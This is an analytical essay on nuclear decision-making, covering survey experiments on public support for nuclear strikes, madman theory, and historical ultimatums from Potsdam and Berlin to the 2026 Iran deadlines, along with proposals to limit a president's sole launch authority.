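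Retaliation is not irrational in itself, since a participant may believe that a president has a duty to reply. A second experiment by Weiner is more revealing. She gave some people a list of nuclear strikes and others the same list with an option not to launch. According to Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*, more people chose not to launch when they saw that option. A president can always decline to fire, so listing the option gives no new information. Some of the people who chose the least deadly strike apparently wanted no strike at all but did not think to say so.

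### How many people would support a strike?

Surveys have found more support for nuclear use than one might expect after eight decades without it. In 2017 Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a ground war against Iran that the United States would win but in which 20,000 of its soldiers would die. A nuclear strike on an Iranian city would end the war sooner and save those soldiers. About 56 per cent preferred the strike if it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48 per cent if it would kill two million. In both cases, around 59 per cent said they would support a president who ordered it.

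*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), by the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues, varied the number of soldiers at risk in a 2024 online survey of 2,957 American adults, with roughly equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. When the story did not mention military deaths, about one person in seven chose the strike. With 100 soldiers at risk, more than one in five did. With 40,000 at risk, 50 per cent chose the strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and 35.9 per cent chose the one that would kill two million.

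One comparison tested prospect theory directly. Some participants could use the bomb to cut expected American deaths from 8,000 to zero, and others to cut them from 20,000 to 12,000. Both strikes would save 8,000 soldiers, but more people supported the one that cut expected deaths to zero.

The options on offer also changed people's minds. Some participants first chose between a ground war and a nuclear strike that would kill two million people. When they later got a third option, a strike that would kill 100,000, support for using a nuclear weapon rose from 27.6 to 40 per cent. Some people who had rejected the larger strike accepted the smaller one, and one of them wrote that it was "kind of like a bargain". Among participants who had first seen the smaller strike, adding the larger one left total support almost unchanged, at about 32 per cent.

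Punitive attitudes mattered more than party. The researchers counted how many of eight such attitudes each person held, such as support for the death penalty or the belief that some people deserve to suffer. Those with at least five were almost five times as likely to choose a strike as those with one or none. Overall, 43.5 per cent of Republicans and 20.6 per cent of Democrats supported the smaller strike, but among the most punitive people in each party the figures were 46.9 and 46.7 per cent. Women were more willing than men to use the bomb whenever the story gave a number of American deaths, and less willing when it did not.

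The levels of support are less reliable than the differences between groups. At 40,000 soldiers, support for the smaller strike in the newer study was still below what Sagan and Valentino had found at 20,000, so the level depends on whom researchers ask and when. According to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), people often construct their preferences while deciding, and the effect of the extra option is consistent with that. People may construct their reasons too. Karlsson-Larsson, Slovic and Peterson (2025) asked participants in a similar study to explain their choices and found ten patterns of thinking, including saving lives, deterrence and retaliation. The pattern a person used was related to the choice they had just made.

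### Do leaders decide like students?

Presidents have briefings, advisers and years of experience of hard decisions, but an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs argues that expertise does not protect anyone from these biases. The argument is reasonable, but its author worked on the 2026 survey, so it is not independent evidence.

Experiments on people with relevant experience provide better evidence. LeVeck and colleagues (2014) had 102 policy and business leaders, with an average of 21 years in international diplomacy or strategy, play the ultimatum game. The leaders were more likely to reject low offers than students or the general public, and those with more experience tended to demand more. Joshua Kertzer's *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) compared 162 pairs of results from experiments on political elites and ordinary citizens, and concluded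 that political scientists overstate the difference between the two groups.

Pauly and McDermott argue that leaders' judgement may be worse than average, because politics rewards narcissism and confidence. However, British MPs who read about an automated Russian threat reacted differently from the public in some respects, so the size of an effect in one group is a poor guide to its size in another.

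The public surveys are limited as evidence about a crisis between nuclear powers because Iran could not reply with nuclear weapons in the scenario, so participants never had to think about losing their own cities. Their country was also already at war in the scenario. The results are a better guide to how Americans might react to a threat against a state without nuclear weapons than to what Kennedy or Khrushchev would have done. The virtual-reality study does include the danger to the president's own country, but its participants knew they were in a simulation and could leave it.

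Advisers and time can correct a leader's first reaction. On 16 October 1962, the day he learned about the missiles in Cuba, Kennedy said the United States was certainly going to take them out. By 22 October he had chosen a blockade instead. He had those six days because the Soviet government did not know he had found the missiles.

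## Does it help to seem irrational, and what if the leader is?

An angry or frightened leader may frighten his opponent, so a calm leader might gain something by acting the same way. Madman theory is the idea that seeming irrational makes an otherwise unbelievable threat believable. If a target refuses a nuclear ultimatum because it thinks no sane leader would carry it out, the sender can try to seem irrational enough to do so.

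Daniel Ellsberg, an economist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, set out the idea in a series of lectures in Boston in March 1959, while Khrushchev's six-month deadline over Berlin was still running. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) lists four ways to make a threat plausible when carrying it out would hurt the blackmailer. He can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that he loses if he backs down, or leave the victim unsure what a rational person would do. The fourth way is to appear irrational, or actually be irrational, as Ellsberg thought Hitler was.

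In another of the lectures, he distinguished two kinds of useful madness, as *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (McManus, 2019) recounts. One blackmailer is consistent but wants strange things, and may not mind a war at all. The other is unpredictable, and his victim thinks he is "at least 1% likely to do anything". In the earlier illustration, where the target would lose 10 by conceding and 1,000 in a nuclear war, a 1% risk of war is exactly the level at which the target should start to give way.

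Schelling made the same point with the example of a man who threatens to stab himself on your porch unless you give him $10. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. Neither writer was advising presidents to seem irrational. Ellsberg told McManus that he had meant the theory as a warning about how America's adversaries might behave, and in *Berlin Revisited*, a letter to the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, he described the lectures as an abstract analysis of threats.

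### Mad enough to punish, too mad to stop

When a leader seems irrational, his threat becomes more believable, but his promise to stop once the target complies becomes less believable. The target cares about how much safer it would be if it complied.

Let *q* be the chance of an attack if the target refuses and *c* the chance if it complies. With the same illustrative figures, the target's average loss is 1,000 × *q* if it refuses and about 10 + 1,000 × *c* if it complies, so it should comply only if *q* is more than one percentage point above *c*. A sender who seems 5 per cent likely to attack after a refusal and certain not to attack after a concession will get what he wants. A sender who seems 5 per cent likely to attack whatever the target does is just as frightening, but he gives the target no reason to comply.

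The target may also conclude that it should attack first, because a leader who will never be satisfied, or who might lash out at any moment, becomes more dangerous as he gets stronger.

### Nixon's deadline, 1969

Richard Nixon gave the madman theory its name. His chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, wrote that Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to hear that he was obsessed with communism, that nobody could restrain him when he was angry, and that "he has his hand on the nuclear button". Nixon expected their leader, Ho Chi Minh, to beg for peace within two days.

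In July 1969, six months into his presidency, Nixon sent Ho a letter through a French intermediary, along with a warning that he would turn to forceful measures if the peace talks had made no progress by 1 November. Henry Kissinger, then his national security adviser, repeated the deadline to North Vietnamese negotiators in Paris on 4 August. Ho's reply at the end of August conceded nothing. He died a few days later, and his successors did not change course.

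Kissinger's staff meanwhile planned an attack, code-named Duck Hook, that would have mined North Vietnam's main harbour and bombed the country heavily. They also considered using nuclear weapons. Nixon dropped the plan in early October. His secretaries of state and defence opposed it, large anti-war protests were coming, and he doubted that a short campaign would force Hanoi to settle.

Nixon now had a deadline but no planned attack to back it up, so he tried to frighten the Soviet Union, Hanoi's main supplier, into putting pressure on its ally. From 13 October, American forces around the world went on a higher state of readiness. Commanders had instructions to take steps that Soviet intelligence would notice but that would not look like the start of a war. Late in the month, eighteen B-52 bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew patterns over the far north for three days. The administration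 did not tell the public or most of the officers involved what the alert was for.

Soviet intelligence seems to have noticed the alert, but Soviet leaders made no concession over Vietnam, and nothing suggests that Hanoi knew about it. The political scientist Scott Sagan and the historian Jeremi Suri, who reconstructed the episode, think Brezhnev did not understand what Nixon was trying to tell him, and they call the tactic ineffective and dangerous. Soviet leaders could easily have linked the bombers to their border crisis with China that same month. Some American documents suggest that the alert was really meant to deter a Soviet attack on China, and the State Department's historians leave the question open.

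The deadline passed without an attack. On 3 November Nixon asked Americans for patience in a televised speech, and the war went on for more than three years. Arms Control Association's *A Madman Without a Strategy* (2026), a response to President Trump's threat to Iran, counts Nixon's threat among several American nuclear threats that failed to make a weaker opponent give in. That is a fair judgement, but the episode tells us more about how hard it is to play a madman than about how people respond to one. A secret alert conveys very little about the president's state of mind, and Nixon's calm behaviour after 1 November undermined whatever impression the alert had made.

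### Which kinds of madness help?

Roseanne McManus, a political scientist, argues that strategists have treated several kinds of madness as one. She classifies leaders by whether opponents think they calculate from extreme preferences or sometimes don't calculate at all, and by whether opponents expect this only in certain situations or all the time. Her four cases appear below, with invented probabilities to apply the sum above to each.

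| How opponents see the leader | McManus's case | Chance of attack if they refuse | If they comply | Cost of refusing | Cost of complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will pay any price over one issue | Hitler and the Sudetenland, 1938 | 5% | 0% | 50 | 10 |
| May lose his temper if defied | Khrushchev and Berlin, 1958–59 | 2% | 0.1% | 20 | 11 |
| Will pay any price for everything | Saddam Hussein before the 2003 invasion | 5% | 5% | 50 | 60 |
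| May attack at any time, for no reason | Muammar al-Qaddafi in the 1980s | 3% | 2.5% | 30 | 35 |

In 1938 Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, a part of Czechoslovakia with many German speakers. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, privately thought him "half mad", but after they met he reported seeing "no signs of insanity". Britain gave way because Chamberlain felt sure Hitler would fight over this territory and hoped that he wanted nothing beyond uniting Germans. That hope ended when Hitler occupied the rest of the Czech lands in March 1939, and Britain then promised to defend Poland.

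Western officials feared Khrushchev's temper more than his aims. The British foreign secretary called him "a madman like Hitler capable of anything", and the British government wanted to make concessions over Berlin. Eisenhower refused because he thought backing down would do too much harm. Similarly, if the loss from conceding in the table were 30 instead of 10, the target would still give way to the leader who will accept any loss, but would risk standing firm against the bad-tempered one. Some Americans had also begun to suspect that Khrushchev was acting. Nixon, then vice-president, came back from Moscow in July 1959 convinced that Khrushchev's volatility was feigned. Ten years later, Nixon expected Soviet leaders to believe that he himself was volatile.

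Saddam and Qaddafi fared much worse. British intelligence analysts thought that Saddam calculated carefully but had a distorted sense of what he stood to gain and lose. Officials in George W. Bush's administration believed he would never stop seeking power, so they were not reassured when he readmitted weapons inspectors in late 2002. Ronald Reagan considered Qaddafi "flaky", and in 1986 American aircraft bombed the barracks where Qaddafi lived.

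McManus acknowledges that other factors also shaped these outcomes. She might have emphasized more that Saddam and Qaddafi led weak states that the United States could attack without risking its own cities. Opponents who think a nuclear-armed leader is permanently mad have the same reasons to want him gone, but much less chance of removing him safely.

### What the statistics show

McManus (2020), in *Crazy Like a Fox*, tested the theory on a larger scale. She scored leaders' reputations for madness from news reports, then checked who started military disputes with whom across 62,384 yearly pairings of leaders. Leaders with a strong reputation for madness were much more likely than others to be targeted, so looking mad seems to weaken deterrence. The result held in more than twenty alternative versions of the test, including one that left out American news sources. The figures here include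 her correction of a coding error.

She then examined 759 disputes and found that the target state responded with military action in 42 per cent of them. The next table roughly converts her estimates into percentages for a dispute where a leader without such a reputation would face a 42 per cent chance of a military response.

| Share of the two states' combined military power held by the leader who starts the dispute | Slight reputation for madness | Strong reputation for madness |
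|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 38% |
| 50% | 26% | 53% |
| 80% | 39% | 68% |

A slight reputation for madness helped, but the effect was statistically significant only when the leader's state held less than about 40 per cent of the combined power. A strong reputation did more harm the more powerful the state was. McManus's explanation is again that people doubt a madman will keep his promises, and they worry more about what a powerful one will do after they concede. *Crazy Like a Fox*, a CEIBS summary of her later work, makes the same argument about leaders with very strong reputations.

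The results for leaders with strong reputations for madness in a crisis are fragile. Only about 14 of the 759 disputes began with such a leader, and the effect disappears if reputation is measured over five years instead of one. Correcting the error changed the findings about military power most. Few of the disputes involved a nuclear threat, so the study is better evidence for doubting madman theory in general than for predicting how a nuclear ultimatum would end.

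### When a sane leader can pretend

Pretending to be irrational can also lead to war, because opponents know that leaders do it. *War with Crazy Types* (Acharya and Grillo, 2014) models a dispute that can end in a settlement, a limited war or a total war. If both leaders know that the other is rational, the only outcome is peace. If each thinks the other might be a "crazy type" who always behaves aggressively, a rational leader may copy that type, and war becomes possible.

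A simpler game with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 1 per cent of leaders are crazy, and always make a demand and attack if refused. The rest would back down if refused. As in the three-step game, the sender gains 10 and the target loses 10 if the target concedes, and the reverse happens if the sender backs down. If the target would lose 1,000 in a war, it should give in once it thinks the chance of an attack is above about 2 per cent.

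If sane leaders never pretended to be crazy, every demand would come from a crazy leader, so the target would always give in and there would be no war. But a sane leader could then gain 10 by making the same demand. If all sane leaders did so, only one demand in a hundred would be genuine, and the target would refuse. The game settles between these extremes, with half of the sane leaders pretending and the target refusing half of the demands. A pretender then wins 10 as often as he loses 10, so he gains nothing on average. Crazy leaders attack when refused, which happens half of the time, so the pretending raises the chance of war in each dispute from zero to 0.5 per cent.

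If 3 per cent of leaders were crazy, a target would do better to give in even if every sane leader pretended to be crazy too. Pretending to be crazy therefore works when real madness is common enough to worry about, provided the target believes a concession will end the matter. Acharya and Grillo also find that the madman strategy works only under certain conditions, and they examine how the chance of meeting a crazy leader and the balance of military strength change both sides' behaviour.

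### Four things people call irrational

Opponents, journalists and voters use "irrational" for at least four different problems, and these do not have the same effect on a threat.

A leader with unusual goals can still reason perfectly well. He may value a piece of land more than a million lives, or a heroic place in history more than survival. If others know what he wants, his threat is believable and the danger is fairly easy to foresee, because he will attack over the thing he cares about and can stop when he has it. If nothing would satisfy him, he is much harder to deter.

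A leader with ordinary goals may still order a launch because he wrongly believes that missiles are on their way or that his opponent will never retaliate. Such false beliefs add risk but no leverage, because the other side usually does not know what he believes. Better information can remove the danger if it arrives in time.

Loss of self-control means acting in rage or panic against aims that the leader would recognise as his own an hour later. It can strengthen a threat if the target thinks that defiance would set him off. Most of the risk falls in the minutes after a shock, so anything that delays the order helps. (Ordinary anger and fear affect every leader's judgement to some degree.)

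Illness and intoxication can produce any of these problems. Severe depression may change what a leader wants, psychosis may give him false beliefs, and alcohol weakens self-control. These conditions rarely help him bargain, because his staff hide them. On 11 October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, the British prime minister's office asked for a call with Nixon. Kissinger told an aide to put them off because Nixon had been "loaded" when Kissinger last spoke to him. The British did not know this, so it gave Nixon no advantage. Waiting until morning works well when a leader is drunk, but not when he has an illness that lasts for months.

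LSE's *Trump's foreign policy is unlikely to benefit from a Madman advantage*, an article based on McManus's research, argues that seeming mad may sometimes bring benefits, but that a leader who really is mad is likely to make strategic mistakes.

### Judging a leader from a distance

In May 2026, three months into the American war with Iran, Paul Slovic and Rose McDermott argued in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that President Trump shows many of the psychological characteristics that may lead to an unwise and indefensible use of nuclear weapons. Both have spent years studying how people make decisions about nuclear risks, and they know the experimental evidence well.

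Their warning has the weakness of any judgement from a distance. A pattern in someone's public behaviour can make a bad decision more likely, but it doesn't show what he would do with a launch order in front of him. McManus notes that two psychologists who examine the same person often disagree, and that diagnosis from afar is harder still. CIA analysts believed, apparently wrongly, that Saddam's aggression came from childhood abuse. The Clinton administration thought outside pressure could contain him, and the Bush administration thought it could not, although he had changed little.

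In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association barred its members from giving a professional opinion on a public figure they had not examined. The rule followed a 1964 survey in which the magazine *Fact* asked American psychiatrists whether Senator Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, was psychologically fit for office. Of about 2,400 who replied, 1,189 said he was not, though hardly any had met him. Goldwater sued for libel and won. In 1980 he was one of the two senators who investigated NORAD's false alarms, and their report was level-headed.

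Critics of the rule answer that silence does harm too, if the people best able to recognise a danger are not allowed to mention it. Ellsberg avoided the problem by objecting to the system regardless of who is in charge. In his 2017 book *The Doomsday Machine*, he condemns any arrangement that puts the trigger in the hands of one human being, "not just this one man", in a passage reproduced in *Ellsberg's broad conclusion* (2018).

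### One person's order

Under sole authority, a president who wanted to launch would speak to the Pentagon's command centre and read out a code from a card. The code proves that the caller is the president, but nobody is responsible for checking whether the order makes sense. The centre would then send a short coded message to the crews, who could fire land-based missiles a few minutes later. Two crew officers must act together to launch, but the president can give the order alone.

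In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to be a missile officer, asked his instructors how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. Officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order, such as one to destroy a city for no military reason. General Robert Kehler, a former commander of American nuclear forces, told the Senate in 2017 that he would have declined to proceed if given an illegal order. When a senator asked what would happen next, he said he did not know exactly.

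Other governments publish less about their procedures, and what they publish may not describe what would happen in a crisis.

| State | Who decides, as far as outsiders know |
|---|---|
| Russia | The president. The defence minister and the chief of the General Staff also have terminals, but it is unclear whether he needs them |
| China | The Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping. Nothing public shows whether he could act without the others |
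| France | The president alone |
| Britain | The prime minister, who also leaves sealed letters for submarine commanders in case the government is destroyed |
| India | A political council chaired by the prime minister |
| Pakistan | A council chaired by the prime minister, in which the army has great influence |
| Israel | The prime minister, who reportedly needs the agreement of at least one other minister |
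| North Korea | Kim Jong Un. A 2022 law also calls for an automatic strike if an attack endangers the command system |

A council can restrain a leader who is drunk or enraged, but perhaps not one whom its members are afraid to contradict.

### Schlesinger's instruction, 1974

The best-known attempt to put a second person between the president and a nuclear launch was improvised. By the summer of 1974 the Watergate scandal was destroying Nixon's presidency, and people around him worried about his drinking and his state of mind. He had reportedly told some members of Congress that he could pick up a telephone and millions of people would be dead within 25 minutes.

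Nixon had wanted Hanoi to believe that nobody could restrain him, and his own defence secretary, James Schlesinger, came to fear that this might be true. Schlesinger later said that he had told military commanders to check with him or with Kissinger, by then secretary of state, before carrying out any nuclear order from the White House. The instruction seems to have been oral. No law gave either man a veto, and a general who obeyed Schlesinger would have been disobeying the commander-in-chief. Nixon resigned on 9 August without giving any such order, so nobody found out what the officers would have done.

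### Should a second person have to agree?

Several proposals would formalise the kind of check that Schlesinger improvised. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill in 2016 that would forbid a president to use nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised their first use. The scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman suggested in 2018 that the defence secretary should certify that a first-use order was valid and the attorney general should certify that it was legal. Other proposals would give a vote to the vice-president and the Speaker of the House, whom a president cannot dismiss.

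The most common objection to requiring a second official's approval is speed. A president with ten minutes to respond to an incoming attack may not be able to reach that official, and an enemy could try to kill the official first. If, for example, the second official were unreachable one time in twenty, a rule covering every launch would block one valid order in twenty during those ten minutes. Most proposals therefore cover only first use, when the president is usually not under such time pressure. The line between first use and retaliation isn't always clear, though, because a launch on a false warning is a first use that the president believes is retaliation.

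Opponents also argue that Congress cannot limit the commander-in-chief in this way, and that allies who rely on an American threat to use nuclear weapons first would trust it less. The point about allies has some force, because a threat that needs a second person's approval is harder to believe than one that a single impulsive person can carry out. But requiring that approval would make it easier to believe that the United States will stop if its demands are met. An ultimatum depends on that promise too, and a leader who seems mad cannot make it believable.

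A more practical difficulty is that the president can fire cabinet members at will. In October 1973 Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general refused and resigned, and so did his deputy. The next official in line carried out the order that evening.

Even an independent second person would help with some kinds of irrationality more than others. If a president gave a reckless order in a rage, a calm colleague might stop it nine times in ten. But if the president was acting on a false alarm, the colleague would probably see the same false warning and be less likely to stop the order.

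## What happened when nuclear states issued ultimatums?

Nuclear-armed governments have rarely set a deadline when threatening destruction. Robert Kennedy asked Dobrynin for an answer within a day in October 1962, and Nixon let his deadline for Hanoi pass in November 1969. The table sets out four other cases. Only Khrushchev talked openly about nuclear war. The Potsdam declaration did not mention the atomic bomb, and conventional bombs could have destroyed the targets Trump named in Iran.

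| | Japan, July 1945 | Berlin, 1958 | Berlin, 1961 | Iran, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Unconditional surrender of the armed forces | Western troops leave West Berlin | The same | Reopen the Strait of Hormuz or make a deal |
| Deadline | No date, but "we shall brook no delay" | Six months | End of the year | 8 p.m. on 7 April, after several extensions |
| Penalty | "Prompt and utter destruction" | East Germany controls the access routes | The same | Destruction of power plants and bridges, then of "a whole civilization" |
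| What the target believed | More ordinary bombing would come, and Moscow might mediate | Khrushchev did not want a war but might stumble into one | He thought Kennedy was weak | The United States might attack again even after a deal |
| How it ended | Surrender after two atomic bombs and a Soviet attack | The date passed during talks | Khrushchev withdrew the deadline | A two-week ceasefire, with the strait still in dispute |

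### Potsdam, July 1945

The United States, Britain and China issued the Potsdam Declaration on 26 July 1945. It listed what would follow a Japanese surrender, including occupation, the loss of the empire and trials for war criminals. It also promised that soldiers could go home and that the occupiers would leave once Japan had a peaceful government of its people's choosing.

The Potsdam Declaration did not mention the emperor, whose position mattered more to Japan's leaders than almost anything else. Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, had wanted to include a sentence telling them they might keep a constitutional monarchy under the existing dynasty, but President Harry Truman and his secretary of state, James Byrnes, removed it.

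Japan's leaders also had no way of knowing that the penalty was an atomic bomb, which the United States had first tested only ten days earlier. American bombers had already burned much of Tokyo and dozens of other cities, so "utter destruction" sounded like a threat of more such raids. The day before the declaration, the United States had ordered its air force to drop the first bomb as soon as weather allowed after about 3 August. Nobody in Tokyo knew that this left Japan a little over a week to respond.

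The dispute about the Japanese reply is over the word *mokusatsu*, which can mean to withhold comment or to treat something with silent contempt. On 28 July the prime minister, Kantaro Suzuki, told reporters that his government would *mokusatsu* the declaration. Foreign news outlets reported this as a rejection, and according to a popular story, that translation led to the bombing of Hiroshima.

That story blames the translators too much. By most accounts Suzuki also said that the declaration had no great value and that Japan would fight on. Some historians doubt that he used the famous word. Even a clear "no comment" would have left the demand unmet, and the order to attack had already been given. But the ambiguity did reflect the position of the foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, who wanted to delay a reply because he hoped the Soviet Union would arrange better terms. Stalin had not signed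 the declaration, which looked encouraging in Tokyo, but he was preparing to attack Japan.

The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August, killing between 110,000 and 210,000 people. The Soviet Union entered the war between the two attacks. On 10 August Japan offered to surrender if the emperor kept his prerogatives. Byrnes replied that the emperor's authority would be subject to the Allied commander, which implied that there would still be an emperor, and Japan accepted on 14 August.

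Historians still argue about whether the bombs or the Soviet attack did more to bring about Japan's surrender. Either way, the original ultimatum failed. Japan gave in after the threatened destruction had begun and the Americans had become more flexible about the term Japan cared about most.

### The ultimatum nobody sent

For the next four years only the United States had nuclear weapons, and some people wanted it to use them to make the Soviet Union submit before the Soviets built their own. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, argued that if the United States were truly realistic, it would not let any country that was not a firm ally make atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to invite the Soviet Union to join an international authority that would control all such weapons, and to threaten war if it refused. He thought it would probably accept.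 In October 1948 Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition in Britain, urged the West to present its demands while it alone had the bomb.

Truman never sent such an ultimatum. In 1946 his government proposed international control of atomic energy, without threatening war, in a plan that Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations. The Soviet Union refused to accept inspection while the Americans kept their bombs.

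The strongest argument for the proposals was that the Soviet Union could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. But its army could probably have overrun much of western Europe, which would have made a war ruinous. The American arsenal was also small, with about nine bombs in 1946 and fifty in 1948. In May 1949 an American military study estimated that a planned attack on seventy Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent but would not by itself force a surrender.

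The demand was also enormous, because Stalin would have had to open a closed country to foreign inspectors permanently, leaving him less able to resist further American demands. Russell's plan therefore had a fair chance of ending in the war it was supposed to prevent. When the Soviet Union cut the land routes to West Berlin in 1948, Truman supplied the city by air instead of threatening to bomb Moscow. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and in 1950 Truman's advisers formally rejected preventive war.

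### Berlin, twice

Khrushchev's first deadline, 27 May 1959, passed quietly, without result. He wanted West Berlin to become a demilitarised "free city", but began to retreat almost as soon as the Western governments refused. In January his deputy, Anastas Mikoyan, assured the Americans that the Soviet note was not an ultimatum, and by March Khrushchev was hinting that the date could slip. On 27 May the foreign ministers had interrupted their Geneva conference to attend the funeral of John Foster Dulles, the former American secretary of state.

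The deadline helped Khrushchev get the Western powers to agree to the conference, and in September he became the first Soviet leader to visit the United States. During the visit, Eisenhower conceded that the situation in Berlin was abnormal and Khrushchev dropped the time limit, though both sides could still reverse their concessions.

Khrushchev set a new deadline when he met John F. Kennedy in Vienna in June 1961. Kennedy came away afraid that Khrushchev thought him weak after the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba that April. In July Kennedy asked Congress for another $3.25 billion for defence, called up reserves and urged Americans to prepare fallout shelters. This fits the models of brinkmanship, in which a government that thinks its opponent underrates it has a reason to run more risk.

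Well over two million people had left East Germany since 1949, many of them through Berlin, and on 13 August East German troops began to seal the border inside the city. The wall solved Khrushchev's most urgent problem while leaving Western troops and rights in West Berlin in place. Kennedy reportedly told an aide that "a wall is a hell of a lot better than a war". On 17 October Khrushchev announced that he would not insist on his end-of-year deadline.

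Four days later a senior American defence official, Roswell Gilpatric, said publicly that the United States had a large nuclear advantage. The speech came too late to explain Khrushchev's retreat, though he already knew how few long-range missiles he had. The danger continued after he dropped the deadline. Ten days later, American and Soviet tanks faced each other at a Berlin crossing point for about sixteen hours in a dispute over whether East German guards could check American officials' papers.

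### Iran: the deadlines

In the spring of 2026, the American president set deadlines during a war already under way. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran on 28 February and killed its supreme leader. Iran fired back at Israel and the Gulf states and closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which a fifth of the world's oil passes in peacetime. Iran had no nuclear weapons, but it could hurt the United States by keeping the strait closed.

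*Iran war* (Good Morning America, 2026) and *3 times Trump has given Iran deadlines and then delayed them* (Bedayn, 2026) describe how Trump delayed his deadline for Iran.

| Date | Trump's announcement | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March | Open the strait within 48 hours or lose power plants, "starting with the biggest one first" | 23 March |
| 23 March | Five-day pause because of productive talks | End of that week |
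| 26 March | Ten more days | 6 April, 8 p.m. |
| 5 April | "Tuesday, 8:00 P.M. Eastern Time!" | 7 April, 8 p.m. |
| 7 April | Two-week suspension if Iran opens the strait | About 21 April |
| 21 April | Ceasefire continues until Iran makes a proposal and talks end | None |

Trump's threats against Iran grew as the deadline moved. On 30 March he added oil wells, the export terminal on Kharg Island and possibly desalination plants to the targets. By 6 April he was promising that Iran would have no bridges or power plants. NPR's *Trump warns 'a whole civilization will die tonight'* (2026) reports that on the morning of 7 April he wrote that "a whole civilization will die tonight, never to be brought back again", adding that he did not want this but that it would probably happen.

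Iran's public answer was defiant. President Masoud Pezeshkian wrote that 14 million Iranians were ready to sacrifice their lives, and a junior minister asked young people to form human chains around power plants. The head of Iran's mission in Cairo told Bedayn that the United States had bombed his country twice during earlier rounds of talks, and that Iran would accept only an end to the war "with guarantees that we won't be attacked again". Iranian officials knew that Trump could bomb them, but they doubted that complying would make him stop.

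### Was the threat to Iran nuclear?

Many people who read President Trump's post on 7 April took it as a nuclear threat. The Arms Control Association pointed out that nothing else in the American arsenal could destroy a whole civilisation in a day, but said he might have meant a huge conventional bombing campaign. Vice President JD Vance then said the United States had "tools in our toolkit" it had not yet decided to use. The White House denied that this was a nuclear threat, according to Middle East Eye's *White House denies it is considering using nuclear weapons in Iran* (2026).

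The denial is informative because it weakened the threat. A government that wanted Iran to fear a nuclear strike could have left Vance's remark alone. Trump had also been naming conventional targets for more than two weeks. On 23 April he ruled out nuclear use, saying that nobody should ever be allowed to use a nuclear weapon (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Dismisses Using Nuclear Arms Against Iran as Talks Stall*).

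Larry Johnson, a former CIA analyst, said, however, that Trump had seriously asked about using a nuclear weapon and that General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had firmly refused, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Considered Nuclear Option, Was Stopped by Top General*. I would not put much weight on this claim. Johnson was relaying an unnamed source's account, others have denied it, and he had already changed part of the story, which first involved a struggle over the launch codes. There is no good public evidence that anyone prepared a nuclear strike, but that does not show what Trump was privately thinking that week, and Iran had to plan without knowing.

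### Who mediated, and what Iran gave up

Less than two hours before the deadline, Trump announced he would suspend the bombing for two weeks. According to *Trump agrees 2-week ceasefire* (Mroue, Gambrell and Magdy, 2026), he credited conversations with Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, and its army chief, Asim Munir. Hours earlier, Sharif had publicly asked Trump for two more weeks and asked Iran to open the strait for the same period. Each side could therefore say it was responding to Pakistan's request. China, Iran's largest trading partner, was also involved in the diplomacy, according to Fortune (2026).

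Negotiations had sped up before the most frightening threat. On Monday 6 April Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, told intermediaries that Iran's ten-point plan was "a catastrophe", and Pakistani officials then carried new drafts in quick succession between him and the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi. European Pravda's *Media reveals details of how US and Iran agreed on ceasefire* (2026), which summarises reporting by Axios, adds that the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, told his negotiators for the first time to work towards a deal.

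Accounts of Tuesday conflict. Good Morning America says that Iran broke off the ceasefire talks in response to the "civilization" post. According to Annahar's *Historic ceasefire between U.S. and Iran brings temporary calm to Middle East* (2026), a source quoted by Axios denied that Iran had withdrawn. The post may have led Iran to agree sooner, or it may have nearly wrecked an agreement that was already close. The order of events rules out only the simplest explanation, that Iran would not bargain until Trump threatened to destroy it.

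Iran had rejected a 45-day truce because it wanted a permanent end to the war, but it now conceded and accepted two weeks. Trump also gave ground by calling Iran's plan "workable". The plan asked for an end to sanctions and a guarantee against attack, and would have let Iran charge each ship $2 million to pass through the strait.

Trump's main demand was the "complete, immediate, and safe opening" of the strait. Araghchi offered safe passage "via coordination with Iran's Armed Forces", which left Iran in control. The day after the ceasefire, Iran said it had closed the strait again because of Israeli attacks in Lebanon, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (2026).

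The two delegations met in Islamabad on 11 and 12 April but did not reach an agreement. According to Davenport, the Americans asked Iran to suspend its main nuclear activities for 20 years, and Iran offered five. Iran also refused to send its 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium abroad, but was willing to dilute it. On 13 April the United States began a naval blockade of Iranian ports.

### Since April

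By June, Trump had publicly set at least eight deadlines for military action and cancelled them all, according to MS NOW's *Trump's Iran strike deadlines keep shifting* (2026). The last time, he threatened "bigger" strikes in the morning and called them off a few hours later, saying that all the parties had approved the talks. Iranian state media said that Tehran had approved nothing.

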